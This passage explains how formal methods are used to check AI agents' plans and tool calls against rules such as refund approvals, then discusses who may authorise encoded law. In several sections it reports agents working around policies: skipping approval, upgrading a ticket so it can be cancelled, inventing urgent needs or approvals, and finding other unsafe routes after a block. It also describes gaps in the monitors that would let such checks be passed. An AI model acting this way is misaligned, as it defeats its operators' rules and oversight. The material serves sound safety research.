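| s2 | The agent paid a regular customer 800 euros | issue_large | End |
| s3 | The agent asked the manager | None | s4 or s5 |
| s4 | The manager said yes and the agent paid | issue_large, approved | End |
| s5 | The manager said no and the agent declined | None | End |

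Temporal logic normally describes runs that never stop, so in the model each final state leads back to itself.

### Formulas about every run

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures that branches out from a state. It puts A ("on every run") or E ("on some run") in front of the operators of linear temporal logic. Three combinations do most of the work:

- AG p means that p holds in every state of every run.
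- AF p means that every run reaches a state in which p holds.
- A[p U q] means that every run reaches a state in which q holds, and that p holds in all the states before it.

The ban on unapproved refunds becomes

AG(issue_large → approved)

The formula is false of the plan above, and the model checker returns the violating run:

s0 (start) → s1 (order looked up) → s2 (800 euros paid, approved is false)

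The agent skipped the manager because the customer was a regular. A repaired plan removes that branch:

```
order = look_up(order_id)
answer = ask_manager(order)
if answer == "yes":
    issue_refund(order, 800)
else:
    decline(order)
```

Now every run that reaches a refund passes through the manager's "yes", and the formula holds.

The reporting duty needs its own formula, AG((issue_large ∧ ¬approved) → AF report), with a clock or an end-of-day event for the deadline, as in the linear version. If the agent had added a report after s2 in the first plan, the plan would satisfy this formula but still violate the ban.

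A[¬issue_large U approved] is stricter than the ban, although the two look equivalent. It forbids a large refund until a manager approves, but it also requires `approved` to become true on every run. The repaired plan fails it because `approved` never becomes true if the manager says no. A retailer using this version would reject any plan that allows for a refusal.

### Plans in ordinary language

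*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., October 2025) uses a language model to build a state model from an agent's English plan. The language model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable and sets the starting values. It writes each action as an update that takes effect only if the action's preconditions hold, and adds a "stage" variable to keep the actions in order. It also writes the desired outcome in linear temporal logic, as F(goal), and the model checker NuSMV tests this formula against the state model.

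The plans came from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection generated from formal planning problems and put into English with fixed templates. In a typical problem, the planner has to restack coloured blocks and can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing lies on top of the block. Ramani's team asked only whether each plan was valid, and compared the results with the models' direct answers. The last column below counts output as wrong if NuSMV couldn't process it, whereas the paper leaves such output out of the scores.

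| Model and method | Unusable output | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o directly | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both did better without the model checker, NuSMV. With NuSMV, GPT-4o scored below the roughly 58% it would have got by calling every plan valid. GPT-5's errors with NuSMV were mostly rejections of valid plans. It rejected about 7% of them, but 99.4% of the plans it approved were valid.

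Ramani and colleagues argue that formal checking offers guarantees that a direct answer lacks. But the guarantee covers only the state model. They found cases, though they don't report how many, in which the state model GPT-5 produced had valid syntax and passed the check but didn't fully reflect the plan. A translation that left out the empty-hand condition, for example, would let an impossible plan reach its goal.

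The model checker also had only one run to check for each plan, because a PlanBench plan is a list of steps without branches. A capable language model can trace a single run step by step without one. The problems contain preconditions and goals but no norms, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-5 would have written the formula for the refund rule.

### Plans written as code

If the agent writes its plan as a program, an ordinary parser can build the state model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking stage of this kind to CaMeL, an agent system from Google DeepMind. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from emails and other outside text.

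CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, parses the plan and sorts its parts into tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops. It translates each kind into states and transitions by a fixed rule, so this stage doesn't use a language model that could misread the plan. The system also keeps history atoms, such as `ask_manager_called`, which stay true once the agent has made the corresponding call.

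Every value in the plan carries a provenance label that records whether it was written into the plan, came from the user, came from an outside source or was extracted by the second model. A value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels. CaMeLoT treats values with the last two labels as tainted, and rules can refer to this. The retailer could require that the amount of a refund never come from the text of a customer's email:

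AG(call_issue_refund → ¬amount_tainted)

The model checker nuXmv then checks the plan against the formulas that apply to it. If one fails, CaMeLoT prompts the planning model to repair the plan, giving it the broken rule and a description of the run that violated it. This repeats until a plan passes or CaMeLoT reaches the repair limit. The agent hasn't called any tools by then, so there are no actions to undo.

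Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent on a computer-security desk. One resembles the refund rule because it requires the response team's approval before the agent disconnects a machine from the network. For each rule, they altered a safe plan so that it broke the rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own checks caught one. This confirms that the translation and the model checker work together, but the researchers wrote each faulty plan to violate a particular formula. CaMeLoT also caught the plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from four requests designed to produce bad ones, including a request to skip the approval because time was short.

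A broader test used 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The team could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in CTL. The other six depend on facts unknown during planning, such as who will have access to a file when the agent shares it. On 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. On 59 of the other 75, CaMeLoT and CaMeL's run-time checks agreed on whether to allow the plan.

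### Norms drawn from the user's request

A request can contain norms of its own, such as "ask me before you pay anyone". CaMeLoT can have a language model extract them, but the model doesn't write formulas. It picks from ten fixed forms and fills in the names of tools. A program rejects unknown names and produces the CTL. Four of the forms, applied to refunds, are:

| Form | Formula | Meaning for refunds |
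|---|---|---|
| Precedence | AG(call_issue → ask_manager_called) | The agent can't pay before it has asked |
| Until | A[¬call_issue U ask_manager_called] | The same, and the agent has to ask at some point |
| Response | AG(call_issue → AF call_report) | A report follows every refund |
| Enabled | AG(call_look_up → EF call_issue) | After the look-up, a refund is still possible |

The paper describes precedence as "b is allowed only after a" and until as "b is forbidden until a occurs". Most readers would take these to mean the same thing. But if the language model picks "until", CaMeLoT will reject a plan that declines a refund without involving the manager.

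Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of the 97 tasks, or 88 if conditional actions count. That score doesn't measure whether it picked the right form. In a separate set of 20 prepared cases, every extracted formula was equivalent to the handwritten one, and the formulas passed every correct plan and blocked every faulty one.

The fixed forms help weak models most. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly, it produced a fully usable set of formulas for only 12 of the 97 tasks, mainly because it made up names. Haiku, also without the forms, did so for 96.

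Conditions are harder to capture. One banking request is to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The extracted formula requires that a password change remain possible after the check, so a plan that changes the password every time would also pass.

### Safe plans that fail the check

CaMeLoT's state model omits the conditions on branches and loops and treats every branch or loop as a free choice. The model therefore includes runs that could never happen, and a safe plan fails the check if one of those runs breaks a rule.

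Suppose a plan uses a loop to ask each of the shop's two managers, then issues the refund. The real loop always runs twice. If the model also allows an exit before the first round, it contains a run in which the agent issues the refund without asking anyone. Loops can also make AF formulas fail. If a plan reports after a loop, the model may contain a run that repeats the loop forever and never reaches the report, unless the checker excludes such runs.

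For the refund rule, the missing conditions matter even without a loop. The obvious correct plan is:

```
if amount > 500:
    ask_manager(order)
issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The state model contains no amounts, so it includes a run that skips the manager and issues a refund of unknown size. A rule requiring a request to the manager for every refund would block the plan. The retailer could avoid this by giving the agent two tools, one that rejects amounts above 500 euros and one for larger refunds, and applying the rule only to the second.

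Nikolaou's team acknowledge the false alarms but don't count how many are caused by loops. The nearest figure is that CaMeL's run-time checks let working plans through on 49 of the 97 tasks, and on seven of those 49 CaMeLoT did not produce a working plan that passed. The rules in that test concerned the origin of data, so cautious provenance labels may explain more of the seven than loops do. The team had also switched off repair for nearly all purposes. With repair on, a false alarm often means just one more round of planning, which a retailer can probably accept.

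### Workflows that a developer fixes in advance

In some systems, a developer lays out the steps as a graph and the agent only chooses which branch to take. The retailer can then check the graph once, before any customer uses the agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks.

The tool checks for dead ends and for exits that no run can reach. It can also delete all the human steps from the graph and test whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If so, some run bypasses the manager. The default check is much weaker, because it only tests whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. For one framework, LangGraph, the tool recognizes human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would misclassify a step called `manager_approval` as a language-model call.

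Agentproof compiles each rule about order into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. It then explores every reachable combination of a step in the graph and a state of the automaton. Like CaMeLoT, it assumes that any branch can be taken, so impossible paths can cause false alarms.

The team tried the tool on 18 workflows it had written, each with 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step. The team had included typical faults on purpose, so these numbers don't indicate how common such faults are in real systems.

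### Long tasks and plans made along the way

Longer plans are harder to check because the number of states can grow exponentially. If the model records which of ten optional steps the agent has taken, there are up to 1,024 combinations. With 100 steps, there can be more than 10³⁰. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing states one by one, but these don't always make the check feasible.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey of 38 studies, found that the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies tested model checking on long tasks such as repairing real software, which can take hundreds of actions, so the survey doesn't establish where the practical limit lies. The main search, in May 2026, came before CaMeLoT, whose safe plan for the security desk has eight steps. The team later found that the search had missed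 at least ten relevant papers.

Agentproof's structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. The survey reports that Agentproof finishes in under a second on graphs up to that size, which is correct for these checks, but the published timings don't include checking rules about order on large graphs. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence on Agentproof's speed and defect detection their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study with 18 workflows.

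Plan length may matter less than how most agents choose their steps. A check before execution needs a complete, finite plan, but according to the survey, most deployed agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. The survey suggests checking plan templates in advance, so that each new plan only has to match an approved template. This would suit refunds well, because the steps hardly vary from one customer to the next.

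### What a passed check means

A passed check means the model of the plan satisfies the formula. The formula can still be wrong, and two of the published examples show how easily that happens.

One of Agentproof's sample policies, labelled "Deploy approval", is meant to make sure that somebody approves new software before it goes live. The formula is

deploy → F approve

which asks for approval *after* deployment. By the paper's definition, a run breaks this rule only if a second deployment occurs before an approval. The same formula for refunds would pass an agent that pays out 800 euros once and never asks anyone. The tool's rule language has no operators for the past and no "not" inside "until", so it can't directly express that approval must come first. The test that deletes the human steps does cover this case.

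CaMeLoT's rule for the security desk puts the steps in the right order, but its atom, `request_ir_approval_called`, becomes true when the agent *requests* approval. In the plan that the team presents as safe, the agent requests approval and cuts off the machine in the next step, without checking the answer. A refund agent could pass the check in the same way by asking the manager, getting a "no" and paying anyway. The approval tool could prevent this by stopping the run unless the manager agrees.

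A formula can also pass because nothing triggers it. If a developer renames `issue_refund` to `pay_customer` and nobody updates the definition of the atom `issue_large`, that atom is never true, so AG(issue_large → approved) holds for every plan.

The agent may also depart from a plan that passed, so *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan verifier with a monitor that checks each tool call.

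The retailer can catch most of these mistakes by running the checker on a few plans it knows are bad: one where the agent pays without asking, one where it asks after paying, and one where it pays despite a refusal. If any of them passes, the formula, the atoms or the state model needs correcting before the agent gets access to the payment system.

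## Enforcing formal norms while an agent acts

An agent can depart from a plan that has passed a model checker, and some facts emerge only while it acts. Suppose an agent plans a refund of 450 euros, which needs no approval. The customer then sends a photo of a second broken item, and the agent raises the amount to 650 euros. Paying that amount without approval would break the refund rule, even though the original plan complied with it.

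Soteria, a November 2026 system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, adds a monitor that checks every tool call. When He and colleagues switched the monitor off, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks while working from mostly verified plans.

### Testing each call against the trace

A monitor sits between the agent and its tools and records a trace of tool calls and their results. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace and tests whether the longer trace breaks a rule. If it does, the tool doesn't run and the agent gets an error message. Otherwise the tool runs and the monitor records the result.

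In a notation close to Soteria's, the ban on unapproved refunds is

∀c: issue_refund. c.amount > 500 → ∃c′: ask_manager. (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.refund = c.refund ∧ c′.amount = c.amount ∧ c′.result = "yes")

where c′ ≺ c means that c′ came before c. Every refund above 500 euros needs an earlier request to the manager about the same refund and amount, and the answer must have been "yes". The agent's attempts to pay for the two broken items might then go like this:

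| Proposed call | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| issue_refund(R7, 650) | Blocks it, because nobody has asked the manager | None |
| ask_manager(R7, 650) | Allows it | "no" |
| issue_refund(R7, 650) | Blocks it, because the answer was "no" | None |
| issue_refund(R7, 500) | Allows it | 500 euros paid |

The agent could now pay the other 150 euros separately, unless the formula adds up all refunds on the same order.

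The trace also has to be reliable. If the agent fills in the manager's answer itself, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that depends on that answer. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats sound records of where data came from as a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history.

### Duties that blocking cannot enforce

Blocking calls can enforce the ban, which an agent can break only by making a call, but not the duty to report, which an agent breaks by failing to make one. Suppose the agent learns at noon that the person who approved a 650-euro refund was not a manager. At three o'clock it has not breached the duty, because it can still report. If it has not reported by midnight, it has breached the duty, but there is no call to block.

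Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, whose breaches always show up at a definite point in a run, from liveness properties, which only require that something happen eventually. "The clerk reports at some point" is a liveness property, so a monitor can never find a breach while the agent is still running, because the report could still come later. Adding a deadline makes the duty a safety property. The monitor can then detect a breach once the deadline has passed, by which time it is too late to prevent it.

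A countdown at least allows a warning before a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses one for traffic rules, such as the rule that a self-driving car must start within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. When the condition becomes true, the monitor starts counting down from K steps. The required response resets the count, and the rule is violated if the count runs out. As defined in the paper, the countdown accepts a response one step late. This hardly matters when a step lasts a tenth of a second, but if the retailer counted in days and set K to 0 for "the same day", a report filed the next day would pass.

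A monitor can also use the end of the task as a deadline for duties. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of open duties and doesn't let the agent finish while any remain. The system also treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, and works out which calls would make a later breach unavoidable. For example, if the agent could no longer file a report after closing the case, MENTOR would block the call that closes it. But an agent can keep making harmless calls without ever filing the report. On one benchmark, MENTOR lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if duties are still open.

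The remaining options are to have ordinary software file the report, which works if the report is a standard form, or to start from a plan in which every path includes filing it.

### How Soteria combines a plan and a monitor

Soteria's rules are formulas over tool calls. Under one airline rule, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it:

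∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true)

Here rid is the reservation number and r is the result of the call. The check has to be for the same reservation and confirm that none of its flights have been flown.

In Soteria, the planning model writes its plan directly as states and transitions. Each transition contains at most one tool call and can have a condition, such as "the customer booked within the last 24 hours". Unlike CaMeLoT's model checker, Soteria's verifier takes these conditions into account, so it can accept a plan in which the agent asks the manager only about refunds above 500 euros. Soteria's plans can't contain loops, except for a built-in step that repeats an action for each item in a list.

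Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every rule holds at the end of every path. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if it is 24 hours or less. No path checks whether any flight has already been flown, so Dafny rejects the plan. The planning model then gets the name of the broken rule and tries again. After eight failed retries, the agent works from the plan that came closest to passing.

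As it works, the agent sees the remaining steps, without the branches that earlier results have ruled out. It can depart from these steps as long as it breaks no rule, for instance to look up a second reservation for the customer. If it tries to cancel before running the flown check, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to run the check first. The agent can then cancel if the result is "true". If the result is "false", a correct plan leads to a refusal.

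Soteria handles obligations mainly by checking the plan. One of its rules requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. Dafny accepts a plan only if this happens on every path, and the monitor checks again for unmet obligations at the end of the task. But only two of the study's 98 formulas require a later action, so the study provides much more evidence about prohibitions than about obligations.

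### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as editing documents. They compared it with an agent that had only the written policy and with three existing guardrails. No run with Soteria broke a formula, while the best baseline had no violations in 93% of tasks.

The table gives the percentage of airline tasks that the weakest and strongest of the four models completed. The last two columns count only tasks without a violation.

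| Tasks and model | Completed without a guardrail | Best baseline, no violation | Soteria, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

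Across all models and benchmarks, Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above that of the best baseline, and 1.7 times as high on average. The largest gain, for Opus on retail, came mostly from having a plan that specified when to act, rather than from preventing violations. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a human.

The paper's claim that safety need not reduce usefulness doesn't hold on Toolathlon. Opus completed 30% of those tasks without a guardrail and 19% with Soteria, although it committed violations in most of the tasks it completed without one. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 281 files without a guardrail and 62 with Soteria, which gave it fewer chances to break the rules about writing files.

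On the airline tasks, He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time. Sub-plans are ready-made, verified plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
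| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The monitor made by far the largest difference. The team didn't test it without a plan, so the table doesn't show how much the plans add. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, an older monitor that enforced a translated version of the same rules. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec averaged 48% success, and Soteria averaged 51% with three planning retries instead of eight. That difference could be due to chance, but AgentSpec still let some violations through.

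On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost about two to seven times as much as an agent without a guardrail, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it was cheaper.

### What full conformance rests on

Conformance in this study means that the agent broke none of the 98 formulas, and the monitor blocks any call that would break one. Apart from the two rules about later actions, any working monitor would therefore achieve full conformance. Conformance does not measure whether the formulas match the policy.

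A language model drafted the formulas. People then went through each policy clause by clause and wrote the missing formulas by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They covered only rules about changing data, and only if a trace of tool calls can reveal a violation. While auditing the results, they corrected wrong formulas and added more. The appendix lists the final formulas but not the drafts or the number of corrections, so it is unclear how many violations Soteria would have let through with the model's formulas alone.

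Some of the final formulas still differ from the rules they represent. The airline pays 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. Another formula, meant to stop agents from deleting important files with `rm`, blocks any command that contains the letters "rm" and an ending such as ".csv". It would also block `python format.py sales.csv`, which might not delete anything.

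A third gap concerns upgrades made in order to cancel. Without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a passenger to business class because business tickets can be cancelled. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their formulas forbids it, so an agent could make the upgrade, look up the booking again, run the flown check and cancel.

The airline policy also requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. Soteria's formulas omit this requirement because the customer confirms in conversation, not through a tool. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, add a tool that records the confirmation in the trace. But the agent operates that tool, so the trace shows only that the agent reported the customer's agreement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking,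 describes TemporalGuard, which instead treats the conversation as the trace and translates each message into atoms. Translating messages while the agent is working reintroduces the risk of translation errors.

### Who writes the rules

Other recent monitors divide the work between people and models differently. Agent-C is the system of Kamath and colleagues.

| System | Source of the rules | What happens after a block | Duties |
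|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | A model drafts them and people correct them | The agent gets the reason and the rest of its plan | The plan has to include them |
| Agent-C | Developers write them, or a model does | The model generates a different call | A run that ends with one open counts as an error |
| MENTOR | Models write and test them | The agent gets the reason and a call that would comply | The agent can't finish, up to a limit |
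| ProbGuard | Experts define unsafe states, and software learns the risks from past runs | The agent stops or gets a warning | A countdown |

Developers using Agent-C write rules such as "before this call, that call must have happened". Agent-C allows a call if some continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule. Its guarantee covers only runs that end without an error. On retail tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 93% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed while following the rules from 77% to 80%.

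Agent-C enforces a rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer insisted, and Agent-C blocked the attempt. Kamath and colleagues' formula for the rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and doesn't check that the card exists, although they call the formula a faithful translation. When they had Sonnet 4.5 write the rules, the rules differed from the handwritten ones, but the scores on the retail tasks were identical.

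In MENTOR, no human checks the translation. One model translates the manual, a second writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and an ordinary program compares the labels with the formulas' verdicts. A third model settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues then scored the agents with the benchmarks' own evaluators instead of MENTOR's formulas, so wrong formulas could lower the scores. The scores are therefore more informative about the translation than Soteria's 100%. The share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini got right in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 55% to 64% on airline tasks but only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. Compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation.

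### What an agent does after a block

An agent that is told only that a call is forbidden often gets stuck. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, a user without an urgent reason asks for business class on a short flight, which the manual forbids. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and in five runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly required the customer's confirmation for all of them.

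Explaining a refusal can lead an agent to invent facts that satisfy the rule. When the booking tool rejected business class and mentioned the exception for urgent needs, agents without a monitor often made up an urgent need. MENTOR instead suggests the same booking in economy class. A refund agent that reads "needs a manager's approval" might likewise invent an approval, so the retailer should accept approvals only from a tool that managers operate.

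Agents also look for other ways to reach the goal when a monitor blocks an action. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Because the agents found other unsafe routes, they still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey calls this loss the verifier tax. The finding comes from a single study, and Soteria's airline and retail results suggest that a good plan can avoid much of this loss.

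ProbGuard intervenes before there is anything to block. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and the agent is out of the kitchen, and learns from past runs how often one situation leads to another. If the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and Wei compared the two responses on simulated household tasks, with a threshold of 90%:

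| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness but let more unsafe runs through. The estimates came from 30 runs per task, while a formal guarantee would have needed at least 530. False alarms can also be frequent. In the driving tests, there were none at a threshold of 30%, but they occurred in three quarters of the safe cases at 50% and in all of the safe cases at 70%.

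A retailer shouldn't block an approved refund because similar cases have gone wrong before. For the reporting duty, though, a false alarm only produces an unnecessary reminder. If reports still open at five o'clock have often gone unfiled in past runs, the monitor can alert a manager while there is still time to file the report.

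## Who may approve the formal version and who answers for it

When a monitor blocks a refund, it enforces one reading of the policy. Someone chose that reading, even if a model wrote the formula and nobody noticed the choice. Horner and colleagues say that every encoding of a legal text is an interpretation. Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who studied the question for New Zealand, deny that any rule in natural language leaves nothing to interpret, though some coders hope to avoid the problem by encoding only such rules. Even "above 500 euros" needs interpreting if a customer paid in dollars, or returns half of an order on Monday and the rest on Tuesday.

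### Who can settle what a text means

An authentic interpretation is a reading that binds everyone, as the text itself does. In civil-law countries, the term traditionally refers to a reading by the legislature, and Austria's civil code allows only the legislature to explain a statute in a generally binding way. Horner and colleagues use the term for readings by courts, which they consider the only authority able to give one. Ideally, a gold standard would match the authentic interpretation, but most provisions don't have one. Courts rule only on disputes that somebody brings, and only on the provisions that affect the outcome. A telecoms company could close thousands of complaints under the clause on consent without a judge ever considering that clause.

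Even small choices about what a word means can be a court's to make. *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, describes software that links every defined term in a country's statutes to its definition. In older laws, drafters sometimes used a defined word in another sense by mistake, and only a court can decide whether a particular use has the defined meaning. Software that links every use therefore applies the defined meaning without the authority to do so.

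| Who | What they can settle | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The text, and often its meaning for the future | Courts, where the constitution allows it |
| Court | The meaning of the provisions in dispute | A higher court, or the legislature by changing the law |
| Agency | How it applies the law until someone challenges it | Courts |
| Company | Its internal policy, but not the law or an agreed contract | Courts |
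| Programmer or vendor | How the code expresses a reading that someone else has approved | The client |

Courts in different countries give different weight to an agency's reading of a statute. US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute for 40 years, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

The retailer can rewrite its refund rule when the formal version exposes a gap, which an agency can't do with a statute. It has less freedom with the refund terms it offers customers, because EU consumer law generally gives an unclear standard term the meaning most favourable to the consumer. The retailer therefore can't just formalize the reading it prefers.

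Programmers and vendors often make choices that the table doesn't assign to them, such as entering "24 hours" for "promptly". The retailer needs to find those choices and either adopt or reject them.

### Three views on the status of code

The debate about the formal version's status comes mainly from "rules as code", a movement that began in New Zealand in 2018. Its supporters want governments to publish rules in a form computers can process, ideally drafted together with the written text.

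A minority want the code itself to be the law. Parliament would enact the program, and software could generate the English version from it. This is attractive because the two versions should not diverge. *Rules as code* (Wong, 2020) includes this arrangement in a seven-level scale of digitisation.

Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes oppose enacting code as law. According to *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), the New Zealand Law Foundation's summary of their report, they argue that it would undermine the separation of powers and the role of judges, and give the executive too much power. They support coded models of the law as long as these remain subordinate to the written law. Enacting code also wouldn't end disputes about meaning. If parliament enacted a program containing the atom vehicle(X), somebody would still have to decide whether it is true of a bicycle.

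Most supporters want an official version that courts can reject. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper, propose that governments publish one alongside the text. They discuss McIntyre's objection that code replaces judges' evolving values with the programmer's and entrenches past choices. They answer that every agency and business with a rule-based system has already interpreted the law and coded it, usually less openly than a government would. Crawford (2025), in *Rules as code, the rule of law*, makes the related point that legislation is already so complex that few people can engage with it in the way legal scholars imagine.

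These replies answer the objection that nobody should code the law. They are weaker against the objection to giving a coded version official status, because a government's version may discourage people from questioning it, whereas nobody mistakes a bank's software for the law. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* warns that overly rigid interpretations would undermine people's freedoms.

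Supporters also disagree about how much weight an official version should have. Mohun and Roberts want the government to vouch for the code and be accountable for errors, though they leave open whether it would be liable to a company that relied on a faulty version. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office says on its project website that the code is only explanatory. It compares the code to the explanatory notes it already writes for new laws, which courts can admit as evidence in some circumstances.

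The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (July 2026) proposes state-authorised encodings that courts, agencies and AI systems would share. The text would stay binding, and the code is not supposed to affect its interpretation. Elements that call for judgment would have to remain visible instead of silently becoming fixed rules. An encoding would meet that condition if it left "promptly" for a person to decide, but not if it simply replaced the word with "24.0".

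The promise not to affect interpretation will be harder to keep. If every agency runs the same encoding, the interpretation built into it will decide most cases before any judge considers them. But if the shared encoding is public, critics can find an error in one place and a single correction can reach everyone.

The remaining view is that a formal version is a private tool with no legal standing. This describes most systems in use, including the retailer's, and their owners bear the risk that a court will disagree with their reading of the norms. The drawback is that the people affected usually can't inspect that reading. Mohun and Roberts add that a company with exclusive control over an encoding can lock its customers in.

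Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office combines the official and private approaches in layers. It would publish only the logical structure of the legislation on how banks vet customers. The responsible department would add its view of the law, the regulator its guidance, and the bank's developers the bank's own procedures. Each added layer makes the code more useful and easier to challenge in court. A company that has a model formalize such rules should keep the layers in separate files so that a bank employee can tell whether a customer failed a legal requirement or an internal one.

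### Official advice on drafts by AI

In 2026, the OECD wrote that it expects AI may make it possible to encode and maintain law on a scale that was previously difficult. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office warned the same year that using AI to encode existing statutes would increase the risk of changing their legal effect in ways that are extremely hard to trace. It prefers to encode new laws during drafting, when the drafter can still correct any mistakes found. Once a law is in force, only a court or the legislature can correct them.

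Both are probably right, and together they make review the bottleneck. Vetting one airline refund policy took several person-hours in Amazon's test, and a model can draft rules much faster than people can vet them.

Some New Zealand laws already let agencies make decisions with automated systems. In 2021, Barraclough and colleagues said Parliament should give more guidance on how to assess whether such a system is reasonably reliable, including whether its interpretation of the law is legally reliable. Tests for crashes or arithmetic errors would not cover legal reliability. The same question applies directly to drafts by AI.

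### Robodebt and the Air Canada chatbot

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated a reading that the law did not support. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If someone earned 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then lost the job and received benefits for the other 13, the average would be 500 dollars per fortnight. The arithmetic is correct, but it would show undeclared income throughout the time on benefits and produce a debt the person didn't owe.

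People who received a debt notice had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In July 2023, a royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Members of the appeals tribunal rejected some of the debts from 2017 onwards, but the government neither appealed those decisions nor stopped the scheme. An authoritative ruling came in November 2019, about four years after the scheme started, when the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging invalid after the government had conceded the point.

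In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot's misstatement of the airline's own policy. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

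Both cases are relevant to the retailer's situation, though neither involved autoformalization. Officials designed Robodebt's calculation without a language model, and the Air Canada decision doesn't mention a formal version of the policy. The tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

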